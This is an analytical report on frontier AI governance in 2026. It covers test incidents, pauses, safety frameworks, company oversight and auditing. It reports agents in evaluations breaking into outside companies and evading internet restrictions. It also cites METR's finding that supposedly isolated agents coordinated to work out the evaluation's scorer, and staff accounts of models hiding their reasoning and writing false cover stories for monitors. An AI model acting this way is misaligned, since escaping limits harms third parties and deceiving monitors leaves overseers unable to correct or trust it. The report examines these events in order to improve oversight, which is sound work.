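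A developer can also treat such a duty as paperwork. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He thinks a company could game a required risk report fairly easily.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had chosen to run the test, and no criminal had obtained the agents and no customer was using them.

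The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), says that the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the public announcement to 21 July. OpenAI therefore took a week after the intrusion ended to connect it with its own test, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

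*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which METR published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A threat model limited to malicious people would have missed this.

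Several of OpenAI's decisions mattered here. It relied on isolating the agents from each other, but either did not measure whether the isolation was working or did not act on the measurement. Isolated agents should never exchange messages, so the first message could have triggered an alarm. The agents could also reach a real company's servers, although a hacking test needs only practice targets. OpenAI ran the agents in large numbers, which gives a rare failure many more chances to occur.

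It is harder to decide whether to keep safeguards on during testing. Testers often switch off a model's refusals and filters to measure its full hacking ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. This removes a layer of protection while the model has attack tools and instructions to use them, so the isolation and monitoring have to be better than those around a public product.

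### Tests as deployments

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April, so the problem may have gone unnoticed for more than three months. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Meta's Muse got onto the internet during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm, because of what Meta called a misconfiguration.

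Reading a sample of conversations would probably not have caught these cases. If Anthropic's three intrusions each came from a single run (the actual number of runs may be higher), a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs out of the 141,000 would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. An automatic check for connections to outside addresses could cover every run.

A test gives a model affordances, just as a product does, and often more of them. The invented company might use the same model in these three ways:

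| Use | What the model can reach | Safeguards | Who might notice a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant without email | The user's conversation | Refusals and filters on | Users, support staff and automatic monitoring |
| Staff coding assistant | Internal code and machines that run it | Some filters off, so that engineers can work | The engineer who set the task |
| Hacking evaluation | Attack tools, a practice network and other copies of the model | Refusals off on purpose | Whoever reads the logs, perhaps days later |

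An assessment that began with the public assistant would start with the least powerful set-up. If the practice network has a route to the internet, one wrong setting can turn the evaluation into an attack on strangers. Before the agents start, somebody who didn't design the test should try to reach an outside address from inside the practice network. This check takes a few minutes, and the company should repeat it after every change to the network. It should require the same of any contractor that runs the tests, since the company's model would still cause any damage.

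Anthropic did more than correct settings. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These steps reduced the immediate danger but also stopped work that could reveal what the models were able to do. A long halt would leave a developer knowing less about the models its staff were still using.

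### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases before training

*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned run until 28 August. Another failure followed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The August measures had evidently not blocked every way out of the training environment. The second failure also happened during training, before a release assessment would usually take place.

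OpenAI has also paused internal use of a long-horizon model, which is designed for lengthy tasks. An internal pause is the easiest kind of rollback. It mainly delays the company's own work, so a developer can pause on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a public service. Pausing becomes harder as staff come to rely on the model. If the invented company's engineers can no longer maintain their code without it, they will hesitate to switch it off.

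OpenAI has also proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. The timing makes sense because a model in training may already have tools, and somebody could steal its weights once they exist. But the developer has to argue for the safety of a model it hasn't built, so it can't test how the finished model will behave. The developer can show that the training environment is sealed, that monitors work on existing models, and that it will stop at set points to test the unfinished model. It can also predict the results of those tests. If the model turns out much more capable than predicted, the safety case no longer holds and the developer should stop the run.

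People who want slower development disagree about whether such arguments are a good basis for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He also thinks that, given the state of risk assessment, any decision about whether to block a model will involve contested judgements. Amodei is open to both approaches but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. A cap is probably easier to check, but it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

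### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It also describes steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

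The essay covers four separate restrictions:

- **Release:** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests.
- **Internal use:** it delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.
- **Training:** it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first main stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data.)
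- **Research:** for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

Some news reports confused the release pause with the six-week delay to training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay on release and internal use, but presents the six weeks as a delay to the release. The six weeks apply to the training of a later model, and the release pause has no fixed length.

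Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how much safer the weights are without knowing how serious those issues were or how many remain.

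The limit on internal deployment is the clearest example of a company setting conditions on its own staff's access to a model. It is also the measure with the least public detail. The passage Johnson quotes doesn't name the model, describe the limits or give the test result that would allow full use, so another company couldn't copy the procedure from it.

### Whether the waiting period would help

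The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait also gives human researchers time to study a new model before it works on the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

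Lifland's group has modelled how much these measures would delay AI that can do all AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the median delay would be about two weeks for the first and four weeks for the second. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, presumably because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that last estimate is slightly too low, and says the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

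Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. He is right that this is very little time if nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. But the wait could be worthwhile if researchers found serious faults during it, even if it hardly delayed any milestone. Anthropic could publish how many serious faults it found in each model in the first 14 days and how many in the following 60. If most turned up later, the wait would be too short.

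The rule restricts what a model may be used for, but not which systems it can access. Mynavi News reports that models Anthropic has cleared for safe internal use can do safety and security research during the 14 days. A model could therefore be barred from improving its successor but still have access to security systems, where a misaligned model might do more immediate damage. Preventing that damage would depend on Anthropic's earlier decision to clear the model.

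The purpose is also hard to define. Suppose researchers use the new model to make its successor follow instructions more reliably. They could call this safety work, but customers would also find the successor more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides how to classify such work. An outside evaluator could review a sample of the exempt projects and publish the share it would have classified differently.

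Outsiders also have trouble checking the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The blog accepts that the schedule changed, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But a real delay doesn't show that the January model will be safer. To show that, Anthropic would need to publish the standards it set for starting the run and say whether it met them.

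Evaluators who work inside the company could settle some of these questions. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", but thezvi says AI companies have not fully delivered this, partly to protect trade secrets. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's finding about faster progress. An evaluator who sees the evidence but can't publish it gives some assurance, but the public then has to trust the evaluator as well as the company.

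### A duty to assess internal models

Amodei concedes that voluntary measures aren't enough. In passages that Lifland quotes, he proposes requiring frontier companies to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they start training it or deploy it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's leaders published their own plan hours later. It relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role.

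Such a duty would move the first assessment to a much better time, but its value would depend on how legislators defined internal deployment. If the definition left out evaluations, the law might not cover a case like the Hugging Face incident. A duty that applied only to new models would also exclude an old model that staff had connected to new tools. Companies could reassess an internal model whenever its permissions widen, as they would a public one.

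No one has yet shown that these assessments prevent internal incidents. Companies can report only the failures they find, so better monitoring will at first raise the reported number even if the true number falls. A regulator could get a fairer measure by staging harmless test breaches in each company's systems and recording how long staff take to notice them.

### What a threat model of internal use has to answer

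Internal use deserves as much scrutiny as a release, but not the same tests. The invented company doesn't need to know whether its engineers will trust medical advice from a coding agent. Before it gives the new model to staff, it needs answers to these questions:

- Who can start the model, including contractors and automatic processes that no person supervises?
- What can it read, change or spend, and what could it reach if one setting were wrong?
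- Which safeguards are off, why, and what replaces them?
- How many copies will run at once, and for how long without a person checking?
- What would show within an hour that the model had left its limits, and who would tell any outsiders affected?
- Can its work alter its successor, the systems that monitor it, or the evidence that the release committee will see?
- Who can stop it, and what would stopping it cost them?

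The company might let the model suggest changes to its release software but require an engineer to approve each one. It might also deny the model access to the logs that record its actions. These limits would leave most of the 50,000 weekly tasks unaffected.

If only the head of research can stop the model, and her project will miss its deadline without it, she has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before stopping it. The company should let the engineer on duty suspend the model immediately, and require somebody outside the research team to agree before it starts again.

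## How company practice compares with the recommendations

Official guidance recommends that AI developers trace how their models could cause harm, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and explain in writing why they deployed a model. Some of this is now law, but the law lets developers write most of the details themselves.

### What developers have to do

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). An organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed as part of the "manage" function, but the framework doesn't set a level of risk at which it should not proceed.

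The EU Code of Practice is more specific. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to model the paths to each systemic risk, set criteria for how much of that risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. Its model report must also give the reasons for deploying the model. The safety margin allows for errors in testing. If the invented company would tolerate one leak per 1,000 malicious emails but suspects that real attackers are twice as successful as its testers, it should accept no more than one leak per 2,000 in its tests.

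Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). These fines give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague. For example, a regulator can check whether a company kept a promise not to release a model when more than 1% of attempts to get round its refusals succeed. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate safeguards", because the promise doesn't specify which safeguards are appropriate.

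New York's RAISE Act comes next, as Mondaq reported in April 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

| Source of the duty | Is it binding? | From when |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No | Available since January 2023 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes; signing the Code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
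| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | January 2027 |

### Who decides at three companies

At OpenAI, staff describe a model's dangerous abilities in one report and the planned safeguards in another. In the version of the company's framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and can do so without the group's involvement. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

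OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sealed research environments to use by staff, and another before the public can use it. It says the advisory group "may" review the company's conclusions, so it is unclear which ones the group sees.

Accounts also differ on who prepares the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that the work is divided by subject among senior staff, so they differ mainly over whether to call that a team.

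Whether anybody considers the risks together matters more. A model might look acceptable to both the cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead, yet be dangerous because it combines hacking skill with access to the company's research code. Jain could spot this and act on it if she has the time and authority.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received similar reports and decided whether to deploy. They shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, before deployment. The officer approved training and deployment decisions and also oversaw compliance with the policy. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them, and an officer who does both is partly checking their own work.

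Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with one that relies more on published risk reports. Its August report ran to 186 pages. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the report disclosed an unreleased model that staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Outsiders might not otherwise have known that the model existed.

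Google DeepMind's framework gives much less detail about who decides. It mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework, but doesn't explain whether they advise or oversee. The company aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses a material risk to public safety, but it doesn't commit to publishing its test results. Google may well have a careful internal procedure, but the document doesn't describe it fully enough for a reader to reconstruct it.

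Staff also need a way to object. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic offered anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to impose contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

OpenAI's position became harder to judge in October 2026, after it dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the three then wrote an open letter to the board and its safety committees. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

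Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI is right without seeing the investigation. Even if it is entirely right, an engineer with a worrying test result now has more reason to wonder whom she may show it to. The company could reduce that worry by naming someone outside management, such as a member of the board's safety committee, with whom staff may always share confidential material.

### Grades for the written frameworks

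Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies had made the same promise but not kept it. The graders used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

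One researcher made the first judgements on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another did so for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The weighted averages were low:

| Dimension | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Score if one company had adopted every best practice found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% (Cohere, Microsoft, Naver) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
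| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% (Cohere) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% (xAI) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 7% (Cohere) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31% and the rest between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework includes specific scenarios, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected company network without human help. xAI's framework lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. These scenarios and steps are the beginnings of an event tree, but no company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were, which are needed to compare the branches.

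The companies also said little about how much risk they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Neither stated what probability of such an event it would tolerate. Either company could estimate a 5% chance of causing harm on that scale and release the model anyway without contradicting anything it had written.

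No framework set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Readers therefore had no published threshold for judging GPT-6 Astra's refusals. Almost no company committed to looking for kinds of risk that it hadn't already listed.

SaferAI describes its standard as aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it failed a test that other AI companies passed. The graders' judgements are partly subjective, and small differences between companies mean little. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to write its framework, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it graded G42 too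 generously.

The study's main limitation is that it grades companies' documents, not their conduct. xAI scored relatively well on risk modelling, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its test results. xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. A company with excellent private procedures but a short framework would score too low. The study also can't judge quality, so a company would get credit for setting a precise threshold even if it was far too high to catch a dangerous model.

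### What practitioners say about their work

Interviews with people who do the work can show some of what a document leaves out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how companies try to make AI fair, safe, transparent and accountable. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new.

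The review mostly reports what practitioners say they do, because interviews were by far the most common method in its studies. Interviews featured in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three observed people in their workplaces, through contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Companies say their practice has improved. Before about 2022, many developers had never tested a model for unfair treatment of different groups. Those who did test often acted alone, or started after a "water cooler" conversation. Later studies describe specialist jobs, regular testing and standard documents. One researcher interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that their field had come to take ethics more seriously.

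Several obstacles recur even in the recent studies:

- **Time:** teams struggle to keep their documentation up to date when models change quickly.
- **Authority:** it is often unclear who owns the work, and some companies support it much more than others.
- **Incentives:** practitioners may believe in fairness or safety but still put speed to market or accuracy first.
- **Tools:** general checklists and software often don't suit the product, the industry or the stage of development.
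- **Training:** more people know that the problems exist than know how to fix them.

The invented company could run into all of these problems. For example, a standard fairness toolkit might show that the company's new model treats men and women equally, but miss that the model reassures both when they describe chest pain.

The review also found that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of these issues than those elsewhere, and often said they had learned about them through EU privacy law. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws against discrimination already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. These findings suggest that a law can get a company's attention without ensuring that it does the work well. SB 53 could have the same effect if companies hire people to write frameworks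 rather than to test models.

Frontier laboratories may be quite different. The studies deal most often with fairness, explaining a model's answers, and documentation, and a team that does these well could still be bad at stopping agents from escaping a test. The research also ended before the incidents of 2026. Most of the participants were in the United States or Europe, and only nine papers included anybody from Asia. (The review is inconsistent about the Americans, who appear in about 80% of the papers according to one passage and 38% according to another.)

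Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers of the kind they were reviewing. That gives them expertise, but also some reason to think well of the field's methods. Still, the obstacles they describe closely match what Rismani's interviewees said in 2022, that people got more credit for launching products than for being cautious.

### Departures from stated process

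Companies have sometimes changed a rule around the time it became inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber abilities. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. The timing looks bad, although the draft wasn't a commitment and xAI may have had a good technical reason for removing them.

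Anthropic's change in February 2026 was more significant because its earlier policy was in force. That policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if it couldn't protect them adequately. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

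The justification is that if a company stops while its rivals are level with it, they will continue, and the world may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful developers. The old policy already contained a weaker form of this argument. Under that policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. This argument measures marginal risk against a moving baseline, and it has the same weakness here as it does for published weights.

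Anthropic has nevertheless held back since then, with its pauses in August and its training delay in November. These were costly decisions that the new policy apparently didn't require, and they are better evidence of the company's intentions than the old pledge was. But a pledge also lets outsiders predict what a company will do and complain if it does something else. Outsiders couldn't have predicted the November delay from the February policy, and they can't hold Anthropic to a similar delay next year.

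OpenAI's handling of Astra is harder to classify. Stelling and colleagues say its framework commits it to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds, but OpenAI began releasing Astra within days of rating it Critical for cybersecurity. This isn't necessarily a breach, because such a halt is meant to last until safeguards are adequate. OpenAI had paused some training in August and believed that its stronger safeguards were sufficient.

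Outsiders couldn't check that belief against the framework, which described in detail the security measures for High models but not those for Critical models. The company had in effect promised to stop until it was satisfied, but it hadn't stated its criteria.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that summer. It explained, in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a good reason to revise it, but people will naturally suspect a company that rewrites its limits while a model is approaching them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Such cases would be much easier to distinguish from honest updates if companies published a list of changes with a reason for each.

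### What staff told Axios

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, says that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

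Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. They also debated keeping future frontier models inside the companies and selling only products built on them. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profits before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Mills doesn't name the people who made these claims. Some of the claims are consistent with OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its finding that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Others, including the reports of cover stories, have no public evidence behind them. Employees who contact a reporter are also probably more worried than their colleagues, so one can't infer from two dozen sources how common the view is among thousands of staff.

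The companies didn't dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, pointing to its delay in training a recent model. The fear about profits is a prediction, and the autumn's delays are some evidence against it. It will be easier to judge when a delay would make one of the companies lose its lead.

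### Competition, immature methods or secrecy

Competition is the simplest explanation for the gap between guidance and practice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that American companies can't pause because Chinese ones won't. Investors add to the pressure. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

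Safeguards also take up resources that a company could use for its products. The monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips such monitoring can serve more customers with the same machines.

Companies can reply that the methods aren't ready. Even SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their cyber study. A company that published a precise probability of catastrophe today would probably be wrong. The grades partly support this defence, because even a company that had copied every best practice would have scored only 39% on analysing risk, its lowest score across the four dimensions.

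The median score on governance was 20%, while a company that had copied its competitors' best practices would have scored 75%. Immature science can't explain the low scores, because none of these companies needs a research breakthrough to appoint a risk officer, set up an internal audit or say in writing who can veto a launch. Eight of the 12 scored nothing for having a risk officer, and seven scored nothing for internal audit.

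Some companies may do good work that they keep private. They have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would help criminals do the same. This could explain a missing test description, but not why a framework would leave out who makes the final decision, since that information is of no use to an attacker.

Immature methods probably explain many of the missing risk calculations. Competition probably explains more of the vague commitments, because a company that wants to keep its options open in a race has a reason to write "may" instead of "will". Outsiders can't know how much good work companies are keeping secret until an independent reviewer examines it.

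### Independent audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine internal use, information security and how the company makes decisions, as well as the models it sells.

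The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. At Level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines its risks more broadly. The paper sets this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out that the company was hiding something important.

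A Level 2 audit could resolve several of the disputes above. With access to governance records and staff interviews, the auditor could find out whether anyone at OpenAI still combines the separate risk assessments, and whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to the same pass mark. The tests could stay confidential as long as the public could see the auditor's conclusion and had reason to trust the auditor.

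Auditing is difficult in practice because a model may change within days of the audit. The paper suggests examining things that change slowly, such as governance, periodically, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using automatic checks for the rest. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. For example, an audit of the invented company's assistant should lapse on the day the company connects it to email.

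Independence is harder to arrange, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company pays it and can choose another one next year. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and find other ways to get paid. It also recommends a separate body to supervise them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models or could expect to win such work, so they have an interest in the proposal, although that doesn't weaken the case for it.

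Existing commitments on outside review fall well short of the recommendations. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a report without checking whether the report was correct. None of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The value of those contracts will depend heavily on whether the assessors can publish conclusions that the company dislikes.

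Auditors also need precise commitments to check against. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor can report only that the company considered its safeguards appropriate. A regulator that requires audits could therefore also require companies to state what counts as passing before an audit begins.

Even a thorough audit of this kind can reveal mainly what the company knows. If Mills's sources are right that some models conceal their reasoning from the people who monitor them, an auditor who reads every log and interviews every researcher could be misled in the same way as the company. To avoid this, the auditor would have to test the model using methods that the company didn't design and the model hadn't encountered in training.
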